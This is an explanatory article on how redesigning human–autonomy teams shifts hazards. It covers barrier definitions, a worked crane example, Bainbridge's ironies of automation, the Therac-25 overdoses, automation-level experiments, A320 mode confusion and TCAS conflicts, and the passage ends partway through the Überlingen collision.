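# How Changes in Human–Autonomy Teaming Create New Hazards and Make Old Ones Dominant

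## What a teaming design is and how changing it shifts hazards

A human–autonomy team consists of people and at least one machine that can choose some of its own actions, working interdependently on a shared task. Examples include a self-steering ship and the officer who monitors it from shore, or an air traffic controller and the software that proposes a landing order. Organisations usually add the machine to make the work safer or cheaper, and often succeed, but the change also moves people to another workstation or task, or out of the operation. This can worsen hazards that those people used to control and create new ones. Safety engineers therefore have to reassess every hazard after a redesign, including those with no obvious connection to the machine.

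### The basic terms

Researchers define a human–autonomy team differently. In *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese requires two or more members working interdependently toward a common goal, with at least one autonomous agent that fills a unique role and has a significant degree of agency. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) also require the machine to communicate, make its intent understandable, and share an understanding of the task and of each member's strengths with its human partners. They distinguish autonomy from automation, which performs a narrow, pre-programmed job. For example, a pilot treats an autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls but would balk at replacing a trusted wingman with an autonomous drone.

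The looser definition works better for hazard analysis because analysts need to study machine partners that communicate badly or hide their intent, and these would fail the test that Lyons and colleagues set. Calling a human and a machine a "team" also doesn't establish who is in charge. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) treats control as a separate matter that depends on the mission or task.

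The teaming design is the arrangement of tasks, authority, information, timing and staffing between people and machines. In *Developing a Team Classification Scheme for Human-Agent Teaming*, Chung, Holder and colleagues sort experimental teams along nine dimensions, including role structure, leadership, authority and the direction and medium of communication. A designer can change any of these without changing the hardware. For example, having one remote operator watch two cranes instead of one changes the teaming design.

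A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm in unfavourable conditions. The *STPA Handbook*, the manual for a control-based method of hazard analysis, gives the example of a nuclear power plant. Engineers cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest city, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material, so the release is the hazard. The handbook warns against confusing hazards with their causes, such as "brake failure" or "operator is distracted". The hazard pathway is the chain of events and conditions from such causes through the hazard to the harm.

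A redesign can create a new pathway to the same hazardous state. When comparing teaming designs, it helps to count a hazard as new if its pathway did not exist under the earlier design, even if the handbook would list it as another cause of an old hazard.

The last basic term is the barrier. In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) found no common definition across several industries and proposed defining barriers as physical or non-physical means "planned" to prevent, control or mitigate undesired events or accidents. "Planned" here means that reducing risk is at least one of the purposes. A person can be a barrier, as in Bunn's example of a trained control room operator on an offshore installation who follows a defined sequence of actions when a vessel comes within 500 metres. An auditor can check the operator's role, trigger and procedure.

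Many human interventions have none of these. A driver who slows down because a group on the platform looks unsteady stops a hazard from becoming harm, though nobody planned it. The driver's action counts as a barrier under a wider definition, which includes anything that stops a hazard from becoming harm. Sklet used a stricter definition because some critics complain that almost everything can pass as a barrier, and kept a separate class of "risk influencing factors" for things that act only indirectly, such as an inspector's competence. But the driver's action is direct, and it is missing from the list of barriers only because no one wrote it down.

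### People as undocumented barriers

When Helsinki planned to run its metro without drivers and monitor the trains from a control room, researchers studied what the drivers did. *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011) reports three linked studies. Besides operating the train and its doors, drivers anticipated, interpreted and reacted to events around them, and they connected other people in the metro system with one another. The paper concludes that automation could raise safety issues if it does not account for these roles.

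In aviation, practice often differs from written procedure. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 US airports. Only 12.4% kept fully to the published arrival procedures, meaning they stayed within 300 feet of the prescribed heights and within one mile of the route's centreline. The figure alone doesn't show whether a deviation was a sensible adjustment, such as avoiding a storm, or a lapse. But an analyst who models arrivals from the published procedures is modelling a minority of flights.

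Holbrook and colleagues also cite a finding that 20% of flights have a malfunction that requires the crew to intervene, and that the crew usually recovers smoothly. Reporting systems record little of this work, partly because pilots and controllers regard adapting to routine disturbances as part of the job. Accident investigators implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, so anyone who looks only at accident records will see people mainly as a source of trouble. Uber reasoned this way when it planned urban air taxis, arguing that full autonomy should come as quickly as possible because pilot error is a leading cause of fatalities. Holbrook and colleagues reply that any safety estimate for an autonomous system is "inherently suspect" until someone has established how people contribute to safety.

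The pilots' union ALPA, which has an obvious interest in the result, tried to calculate the size of that contribution in *The Important Data You Dont See* (2024). Between 2007 and 2016, the world's jets completed about 629,000 flights for each accident. If crews manage a malfunction on 20% of flights, they intervene about 126,000 times per accident. Dividing by the 80% of accidents that involve human error gives the union's figure of more than 157,000 interventions for each such accident.

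The arithmetic is correct, but not every intervention averts an accident, since many malfunctions would have ended harmlessly anyway. A joint study by NASA and the US aviation regulator, *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, reports that little or no quantitative data exist on how many accidents crews avert. The added risk from removing a pilot is therefore poorly known, and leaving it out of an analysis amounts to assuming it is zero.

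Sometimes the undocumented barrier is a breach of the rules. The University of York's healthcare guidance, *Identifying hazards*, gives the example of an official view that staff should not accept verbal medication orders and that every prescription should be complete. It warns that enforcing this view could backfire. A machine that enforced both rules would improve compliance on paper, but it could delay medication and drive staff to workarounds.

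### Three kinds of shift

A change in teaming design can rearrange the hazards in three ways, and each calls for a different response.

**A design change can add a new pathway to an existing hazard.** In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) work through an imaginary airport where an AI recommends changes to the landing sequence. They mark each point where information passes between the AI and the controller, list the ways that exchange can fail, and trace the causes and effects of each failure. The recommendation might change too often or take too long to understand. A controller who meets this repeatedly may begin to ignore the AI, or may accept a sequence without understanding it. Controllers could choose a poor sequence before the AI was introduced, but not in this way. The same tool could also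 relieve controller overload, which is a real problem. In December 2023, a heavily loaded controller missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

Changing one job can also create problems in other jobs, which an analysis of the changed job alone would miss. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) covers the step from manual driving to trains that drive themselves between stations with a driver still on board. In a Dutch simulation, the workload of traffic and network controllers rose because information from the automated trains did not fit their existing traffic management system and procedures.

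**An old hazard loses its barrier.** The triggering event may be no more frequent than before, but the person who used to deal with it is no longer there. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, give loss of communication and loss of propulsion as examples. Engineers have long known how to analyse these conventional failures, but they become harder to manage when no human is present. An analyst who looks only for novel hazards will miss them.

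If a machine removes most of one large hazard, every other hazard accounts for a larger share of the remaining harm, even though none of them has grown. Percentages alone cannot distinguish this case from one in which a hazard has grown because a barrier against it was lost, so the analyst needs absolute figures.

### Counting the harm

The usual starting point is risk as the expected value of the severity of harm, a definition that *Definitions and Terminology* traces to a paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre in 1711. For a human–autonomy team it is useful to give recovery a term of its own:

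annual harm = sum over all hazards of (frequency × probability that the team fails to recover × consequence)

Frequency is how many times a year the hazard arises. The middle term is the fraction of those times when neither the person nor the machine corrects the problem in time. Consequence is the average harm when neither does.

A design change can alter all three. A machine may make fewer errors than a person, which lowers frequency. Moving people out of danger lowers consequence. In one case in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a drone inspects a mine under human oversight so that nobody has to enter the hazardous area. The probability of failed recovery can rise or fall, and it is the hardest of the three to estimate because it depends on the undocumented barriers. It also helps explain why a more autonomous machine is not always riskier. McDermid and colleagues suggest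 that cars which share control with a driver may pose higher risks than cars with fuller autonomy, because it is difficult to supervise a machine and take over from it.

A known weakness of the sum is that it gives the same value to one disaster in a century and to a steady run of minor injuries that add up to as much harm. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describes risk by the whole probability distribution of outcomes, which distinguishes the two cases. The simple sum is enough for seeing how a redesign shifts hazards.

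In an invented example, a crane operator moves from the cab to a remote desk, and a machine takes over the steering. The two hazards that matter are a steering error that sends the load off its intended path and a person stepping under the load. Each event that the team fails to recover from counts as one harm, so consequence is 1 throughout.

| | Operator in cab | Remote desk | Remote desk, if recovery for people under the load had stayed the same |
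|---|---|---|---|
| Steering errors | 100 × 1% = 1.0 | 10 × 2% = 0.2 | 10 × 2% = 0.2 |
| Person under load | 10 × 1% = 0.1 | 10 × 10% = 1.0 | 10 × 1% = 0.1 |
| Total harms a year | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Share from person under load | 9% | 83% | 33% |

The machine cuts steering errors by nine-tenths, as its buyers hoped. Although the operator now catches a smaller fraction of those errors, they cause 0.8 fewer harms a year. People step under the load as often as before. In the cab, the operator could look down past the hook, hear a shout and hold the load, but no lifting procedure mentioned this. With the operator at a desk, one in ten of these events ends in harm, up from one in a hundred. That adds 0.9 harms a year, slightly more than the machine prevents.

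In the right-hand column, recovery is unchanged, which separates the relative increase from the absolute one. Harms in the yard would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.3 a year, and the share from people under the load would still have risen from 9% to 33%, only because steering had become safer. The rest of the rise, from 33% to 83%, comes from the lost barrier.

Nobody in the yard could discover this by counting accidents for a year or two, because totals of 1.1 and 1.2 would look alike. Even a large improvement can take a long time to show in a very safe industry. Holbrook and colleagues cite estimates that, where one operation in ten million ends in a fatal accident, a safety measure can take up to six years to affect the accident statistics. The yard's log of steering errors, however, would show a large drop within weeks.

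The remote desk also creates a new pathway to an accident, because the operator now sees the yard through a video link that can freeze instead of a cab window. Suppose the screen still shows a clear yard when a truck pulls into the path of the load. If the machine does not detect the truck, it keeps moving, and the operator sees no reason to press stop. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a similar problem for ships, in which an operator gets no adequate warning that the information displayed is based on outdated data.

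Suppose the link freezes 20 times a year and 1% of those freezes end in harm. That adds 0.2 harms a year and brings the total to 1.4. The analyst must count each harm once, so a worker struck under the load during a freeze belongs in one row or the other. The share of harms from people under the load falls from 83% to 71%, though just as many of them are harmed.

These figures still leave out the operator's own danger in the cab, such as falling from the ladder or being caught in a crane collapse. If that danger came to more than 0.3 harms a year, the move to the desk would reduce total harm, so omitting a single hazard can reverse the conclusion about a redesign.

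A hazard can become the largest one while the system becomes much safer. Suppose the yard fixes the video link, restores the old 1% failure rate for people under the load, and cuts unrecovered steering errors to 0.5%. Steering errors then cause 0.05 harms a year, and the hazard to people under the load causes 0.1. That hazard now accounts for two-thirds of the total, yet the two together cause about a seventh of the harm they caused when the operator sat in the cab. The new ranking is a good reason to examine the hazard to people under the load next, but it doesn't justify putting the operator back in the cab.

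## 1951 to 1987: Dividing tasks between people and machines

In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning the future of American air traffic control, paid for ten psychologists to work out what people should do in the new system. Part of their answer, in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), was a comparison of people and machines that engineers came to call the Fitts list.

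| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns | Repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
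| Inductive reasoning | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The psychologists added that they could not foresee what machines might do later, and machines have since caught up on several entries in the left-hand column. A bigger problem arises when an engineer uses such a list as a design method, giving each task in turn to whichever side does it better. This works only if a machine can take over one task without changing the rest of the work, which is known as the substitution assumption. In the formula for annual harm, the engineer lowers the frequency of errors and expects the probability of failed recovery to stay the same.

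Fitts and colleagues did not make this assumption themselves. They described new flight progress boards, which controllers used to keep track of aircraft. Most centres had arranged these boards so that the assistant could not see what the controller was doing. Assistants could no longer help with much of the work, or learn the controller's job by watching, as they had with the old boards. The aviation authority might have to open special schools to replace the free training they had lost.

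Fitts and colleagues also doubted that people could supervise machines. They argued that a person with little to do becomes bored and inattentive, and cannot make sensible decisions in an emergency without already having followed the traffic. A pilot who leaves the flying to the autopilot may also lose some manual skill. They therefore proposed that machines should monitor people, for instance by making it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. The 1951 chapter that contains their list thus also contains a warning about the main hazard of turning an operator into a supervisor, although they admitted that the claim about poor monitoring still needed testing in workplaces such as power plants.

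### The operator in early hazard analysis

The hazard analysis methods that spread over the next three decades gave engineers little reason to follow up on that warning. Two of them appear in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), a study of a series of radiotherapy overdoses. In failure modes and effects analysis, the analyst examines how the system responds when each component fails, one at a time. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from a hazard and works back through causes, joined by AND and OR, to basic events with known probabilities.

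A third method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), came from the British chemical industry in the 1960s. A team goes through the plant drawings section by section and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to quantities such as flow and pressure. For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it and what would stop it.

In all three methods, the operator typically appears either as a cause ("opens the wrong valve") or as a safeguard ("responds to the high-level alarm"). If the analysis needs a number, analysts assign the operator a fixed probability of error, much as they assign a pump a fixed probability of failure. Suppose a tank overflows when its inlet valve sticks open and the operator misses the alarm. If the valve sticks once a year and the operator misses one alarm in 100, the tank overflows 0.01 times a year. Engineers then fit a valve that sticks once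 in ten years, and the fault tree predicts 0.001 overflows a year. But the operator now hears the alarm only once a decade. If that raises the chance of missing it to one in ten, the tank still overflows 0.01 times a year.

An analyst could reach the right answer by changing the operator's figure by hand, but the methods don't prompt this, because nothing in the tree connects the operator's reliability to the valve's. Newer plants have this problem too. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2024) report that researchers are still investigating how automated systems in digital nuclear control rooms add secondary tasks and new human errors.

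### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained why the operator's reliability would change. Writing mainly about process plants, she argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. This may be an arbitrary collection of tasks, with little support for doing them.

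The operator must also watch the automatic system and either take over when it fails or call someone who can. Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few well-timed actions, while a novice overshoots and makes the process swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice. Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people build it mostly by controlling the plant. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Researchers now raise a similar concern about clinicians who work with AI.

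Besides skill, the operator needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly has no time for this and must act on minimal information. Takeovers also tend to happen when something is already wrong and the usual actions won't work. The operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but is likely to have neither.

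Monitoring, which fills the rest of the shift, is no easier. Laboratory studies had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching for rare events for more than about half an hour. Designers therefore add alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Managers can make operators write down readings, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. If the company installed a computer because it can process more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. The automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault so well that no trend shows until the fault is beyond control.

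Bainbridge argued that a plant should shut down automatically if it can do so cheaply and simply. Failures that develop within seconds also need an automatic response, and if engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. In other cases, operators need regular time at the controls or in a simulator. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. She also argued that the Fitts list is not a sufficient basis for design, because it leaves out how person and computer work together and how the person stays skilled and motivated.

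She did not argue that automation makes work worse overall. One set of experiments she cited found that people controlled a single variable better by hand, but that control was better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She reasoned from findings about attention, memory and skill, and had little direct evidence on how much worse takeovers became as automation increased.

### The Therac-25 overdoses

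The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the United States and Canada had eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Three died from the effects, including one who already had terminal cancer. The machine had little autonomy, but AECL had moved a safety task from hardware to software and left the operator as the last check.

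The machine worked in two modes. For shallow tumours it sent electrons into the patient, using magnets to spread the beam. For deeper ones it fired a beam about 100 times stronger at a target that converted it to X-rays, which passed through a filter. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. The basic hazard of any such machine is that the full-strength beam fires while the turntable is in the wrong position.

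The Therac-25's predecessor, the Therac-20, could work without its computer, which only added convenience. Independent circuits monitored the beam, and mechanical interlocks could stop it. For the Therac-25, AECL gave much of this work to the software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection. The new machine was more compact, did the work of two machines, and had a higher energy that spared more of the healthy tissue above a deep tumour. The cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, treated more than 500 patients with it over two years before its first serious accident there.

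On 21 March 1986, an experienced operator in Tyler typed "x" for X-ray, saw that the prescription called for electrons, and quickly moved the cursor up to change the entry to "e". The software took about eight seconds to set the magnets, and it could miss a correction started and finished in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position, but the beam settings stayed set for X-rays.

The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", along with a reading that it had delivered only 6 of 202 units of radiation. The beam had overwhelmed the detectors, so an enormous overdose registered as an underdose. The operator pressed "P" to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. Later simulations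 suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads instead of the prescribed 180. Three weeks later, the operator made the same quick correction for another patient, who was also overdosed, and both men died.

The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could reproduce the fault. They found that it depended on typing speed, so the operator's skill at typing quickly had made the accident more likely. AECL's engineer could not reproduce the fault until Hager explained how fast to type.

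The Therac-20 had the same error. At a radiotherapy school in Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger had noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever new students started on the machine, sometimes three times a week. After hearing about Tyler, he traced some of these failures to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings, and then to the bug. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the bug only blew fuses. Most of the pathway to harm therefore existed before the Therac-25, and the redesign removed the circuits that had blocked it. The blown fuses were a warning, but nobody had a pressing reason to investigate them while the hardware kept patients safe. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 reused Therac-20 routines.

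AECL's own hazard analysis could not have found the problem. Leveson and Turner describe a fault tree from March 1983 that excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. The tree did include the computer selecting the wrong mode, but gave this a probability of 4 in a billion without justification. The analysts were apparently counting only hardware faults that might make the computer do this.

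### How confirmation lost its meaning

With the interlocks gone, the operator's decision to continue after a stop mattered much more. A "suspend" forced the operator to reset everything, but after a "pause" the operator could resume by pressing the "P" key, up to five times in a row. Malfunction 54 caused a pause. AECL's manuals did not explain the codes, and pauses were routine. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator who saw 40 every working day would clear 10,000 in a 250-day year, and if one of them meant an overdose, it would look the same on the screen as the others.

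An operator involved in one of the accidents testified that she had become insensitive to the malfunctions, most of which did not involve patient safety. Her training had also led her to believe that the machine had so many safety mechanisms that an overdose was virtually impossible. In Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the display showed "no dose" after each attempt, and the operator followed standard procedure by pressing "P" each time until the machine suspended treatment. A fault tree that credited the operator with checking each stop would have included a safeguard that frequent harmless pauses had already eroded.

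AECL had weakened another check before it installed the first machine. Operators originally set some values by hand in the treatment room and then typed them at the console, and the computer compared the two. When operators complained that this took too long, AECL let them copy the treatment-room values to the console by pressing return. The screen still showed "verified" for copied values, although the computer was only comparing each value with itself.

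Some people foresaw the danger, but only after patients had been hurt. After the Hamilton accident, the clinic's consultant recommended a device to check the turntable independently of the computer. In November 1985 Canada's radiation regulator asked for the same protection, and for dose-rate malfunctions to suspend treatment so that nobody could continue it just by pressing "P". AECL cut the number of retries from five to three but did not add the independent check. It blamed the accident on a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It then told hospitals that its new switch design had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed striped burns that winter, the hospital's staff did not suspect the machine, partly because of this figure.

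In January 1987 Yakima had a second overdose, caused by a different bug. The software used a counter to record that the turntable still needed checking, and zero meant no check was needed. The counter could only go up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the software skipped the check. The operator gave the "set" command at one of those moments. A patient who should have received 86 rads may have received 8,000 to 10,000.

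Repairing the Tyler bug alone would not have prevented this. The final repairs therefore included hardware that cut the beam after a single excessive pulse, an independent turntable sensor, and an interlock on the turntable's position. Dose-related stops now suspended treatment, and the messages explained what was wrong. A US Food and Drug Administration official wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software problem, but was confident that the new protections would prevent catastrophic results.

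### Testing the ironies

The Therac-25 accidents support Bainbridge's account of monitoring, but they are weak evidence about loss of skill because the operators used the machine every day. Experiments on the takeover problem came later. In 1995 Endsley and Kiris had students make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, at five levels of automation from fully manual to fully automatic. Then the system failed and the students had to decide alone. Those who had worked with more automation took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, which is knowledge of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. The rank correlation between the level of automation and performance after the failure was −0.84, where −1 would mean that every step up in automation made performance worse. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to the shift from actively working out an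 answer to passively receiving one. That mechanism would operate within a single session, before skills had time to fade.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a meta-analysis that three of them published in 2014. The degree of automation (DOA) rises when a machine takes on later stages of a task, such as choosing an action as well as interpreting the data, or does more within a stage. The "lumberjack effect" is the idea that more automation helps while it works and hurts more when it fails, just as taller trees fall harder. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the studies reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions within each study and averaged the rank correlations.

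| Outcome as automation increased | Average rank correlation | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 | 16 |
| Manual performance after it broke down | −0.34 | 9 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | 11 |
| Workload as people reported it | −0.24 | 12 |

The benefit in normal operation was the clearest result. The decline in performance after a breakdown was statistically significant but less consistent, and workload rose sharply with automation in two of the studies. In the six studies where automation went from interpreting information to choosing actions, the correlations were much stronger, at +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The −0.90 figure appears to come from only two studies, since the other four did not measure manual performance after a breakdown. The change from interpreting information to choosing actions is a plausible place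 to look for a threshold, but these results are weak evidence that one exists.

Most of the participants were students doing simplified tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack model with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. A valve then failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse, and they scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

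Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed while the automation went on working. There is no obvious reason why a tool that helps people manage faults would make them worse at it until the tool itself breaks down or gives wrong advice. They also pointed out that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which plant readings mattered, but a crew can know that a valve is important without knowing whether it is open. With eight crews in each condition, the study might have missed a real difference, and it did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance during the failure. The operators' own ratings did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

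The objection about the valve is the most serious, and it limits what the experiment can show about failed automation. The result is still relevant to Bainbridge. The operator she describes has to step in when the plant behaves abnormally, whether or not the automation is to blame, and these crews coped, possibly because they were still working through a procedure with the computer rather than only watching it.

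Jamieson and Skraaning have a broader objection that better experiments of the same kind would not settle. In a reply to fellow researcher David Kaber, they argue that complex systems are qualitatively different from simple ones, so averages from simple tasks cannot predict what a control-room crew will do. They prefer to base design principles on studies of realistic work. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they describe how their doubts grew over a series of control-room experiments that began in 1997.

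Other realistic studies have not settled the question. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues found that perceived workload in a complex control task fell as automation increased, during both normal running and disruption, and that performance varied least between people at the highest level of automation. But disruption is different from a failure of the automation. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) reports that some earlier studies of partly automated cars found a marked increase in glances away from the road, while others did not.

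Wickens and colleagues accept that few studies have used real operators and that it is unclear how strong the effect is in complex workplaces. Since 2024 the two camps have argued mainly about what should count as an automation failure. Jamieson and Skraaning have used airline accidents to show that real failures are more complicated than a tool suddenly switching off. Some involve pilots who misunderstand which mode the automation is in. Jamieson and Skraaning's critics maintain that the nuclear study was too flawed to overturn the earlier pattern.

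The disagreement affects how much a hazard analyst should raise the estimated probability that an operator fails to recover from a fault when automation increases. The laboratory results justify raising it, but they do not provide a figure that applies to a particular control room. To get one, the analyst would have to test trained crews there in at least two situations: a plant fault while the automation works, and a fault in the automation itself.

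## 1988 to 2002: Cockpit automation and conflicting instructions

Cockpit automation led to accidents that neither test would cover. An aircraft and its automation could both work as designed while the pilots misunderstood what the automation was doing.

By 1988, when the Airbus A320 entered service, a new airliner could fly most of its route by itself. The pilots entered the route into a flight management system (FMS), and the autopilot either followed it or held a height, speed or rate of descent that they selected. This greatly reduced errors caused by fatigue and made navigation more precise and consistent. Jets of this generation have had fewer fatal accidents per flight than those of the generation before. Engines, training and ground-proximity warnings improved over the same years, so automation explains only part of the difference.

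### How mode confusion works

An autopilot has several modes, and the same instruction can have a different effect in each. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* defines a mode error as an action that would suit one mode, taken while the device is in another. The error requires both a machine whose response to an input depends on its mode and an operator who has lost track of that mode.

Pilots can lose track of the mode because they forget to change it, or because the automation changes it for them. An autopilot climbing to a selected height automatically switches to holding that height when it gets there, and the main cue may be a few letters on a display. A pilot who misses the cue keeps giving instructions that suit the old mode. The pilot may not notice the mistake until the flight path looks wrong, which in cloud or darkness can be too late.

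On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud. Each of its two pilots had flown fewer than 200 hours on the type. They had calculated that they needed to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees. On the A320, one knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, and a separate button determined which. The panel showed an angle of 3.3 degrees as "-3.3" and a rate of 3,300 feet a minute as "-33", without the last two zeros.

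The crew probably set the knob for 3.3 degrees without noticing that the autopilot was in rate mode. At 150 knots, a 3.3-degree descent loses about 880 feet a minute. The aircraft, which had no ground-proximity warning system, descended at nearly four times that rate. About a minute later it hit a ridge near Mont Sainte-Odile, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The French investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes. They also considered that the pilots might have dialled the wrong number or, less probably, that the panel had failed. Airbus later changed the panel to show all four digits of the descent rate.

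If the crew did confuse the modes, then the knob, the display and the autopilot all worked, so a failure modes and effects analysis would have missed the problem. In a HAZOP, applying the guide word "more" to the rate of descent would have led the team to the right deviation. But the team could have written down "pilot selects wrong value" as the cause without asking why the two settings were so easy to confuse. Unlike STPA, which came later, neither method required an analyst to ask what the pilot believed about the mode.

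Sarter and Woods (1993) examined pilots' experience of the FMS in service, then gave 20 airline pilots a simulated flight with events chosen to test whether they understood the system and could keep track of its modes. The pilots could operate it in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual ones, where the gaps could matter most if time was short. The experiment showed that trained pilots could have these gaps without anyone noticing in routine flying, but not how often the gaps led to accidents. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* reports four airline accidents from the period that involved mode problems, all in highly automated aircraft.

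Sarter and Woods explain in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* that flexible automation adds work as well as removing it. The pilot has to know more about the system, choose the best mode for the situation, and keep track of which mode is active and what it is doing. Each extra mode helps with some task but gives the pilot one more thing to monitor.

### Orders from two sources

Controllers keep aircraft apart by giving pilots instructions over the radio. After a series of collisions and near misses, the United States began in December 1993 to require a second protection on airliners with more than 30 seats, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Europe followed from 2000. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German report on a 2002 collision, explains how TCAS works. The system uses no ground equipment and tracks the transponders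 of nearby aircraft. At cruising height, it warns the pilots about 48 seconds before the predicted closest approach and, at about 35 seconds, orders them to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend.

This gave crews a last protection against a controller's mistake, but a crew could now receive opposite orders from TCAS and the controller. Controllers could not see TCAS orders on their screens and learned of them only if a pilot reported them by radio.

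On the afternoon of 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines jets were on crossing paths near Yaizu, Japan. According to Aviation Safety Network, a trainee controller noticed the conflict but mistakenly told a Boeing 747 to descend instead of a DC-10. TCAS then issued instructions for the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew followed the controller and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The DC-10's pilot saw what was happening and pulled up, while the 747's crew steepened their dive. Fullbrook (2002) reports that the aircraft came within 10 metres of each other. Another account of the official findings gives a vertical gap of 20 to 60 metres and a horizontal gap of more than 100 metres.

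### The Überlingen collision

Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, the same conflict led to a collision that killed 71 people near Überlingen, Germany. A Tupolev Tu-154 was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo jet with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. They were on crossing paths at about 36,000 feet, and a centre in Zurich was controlling both.

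Several safeguards were missing in Zurich that night. Two controllers were on duty, but one had gone to rest, an unofficial practice that managers had tolerated for years. The practice dated from when the centre rostered three controllers at night, and it continued after staff shortages cut the number to two. Technicians had put the radar system into a reduced mode, which removed the on-screen alert for converging aircraft. The remaining controller had not read the written instructions, which did not explain that the alert would be missing. The technicians had also switched off the direct phone lines to neighbouring centres, and the backup phone system had a fault.

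The remaining controller was moving between two workstations to guide a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen, whose tower he could not reach by phone. Controllers in Karlsruhe received an alert about the two jets just over two minutes before the collision. They tried to phone Zurich eleven times but never got through.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
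| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS issues a climb order in the Tupolev and a descend order in the 757 |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev's crew |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS issues an order for the 757 to descend faster |
| 21:35:19 | The 757's crew report their TCAS descent by radio |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS issues an order for the Tupolev to climb faster |
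| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew were already starting to descend when TCAS ordered them to climb. A copilot with no assigned role on the flight pointed this out, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller's second call seemed to confirm the decision to descend. The controller also wrongly told the crew that the other aircraft was to their right, so the instructor probably searched the wrong part of the sky.

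The 757's crew followed TCAS. The copilot had left his seat, so the captain was alone at the controls, as a pilot in a reduced crew would be, and had to fly the manoeuvre before reporting it. Calls between Zurich and the Tupolev then kept the frequency busy. When the crew reported their descent, the controller was dealing with the Airbus and did not hear them.

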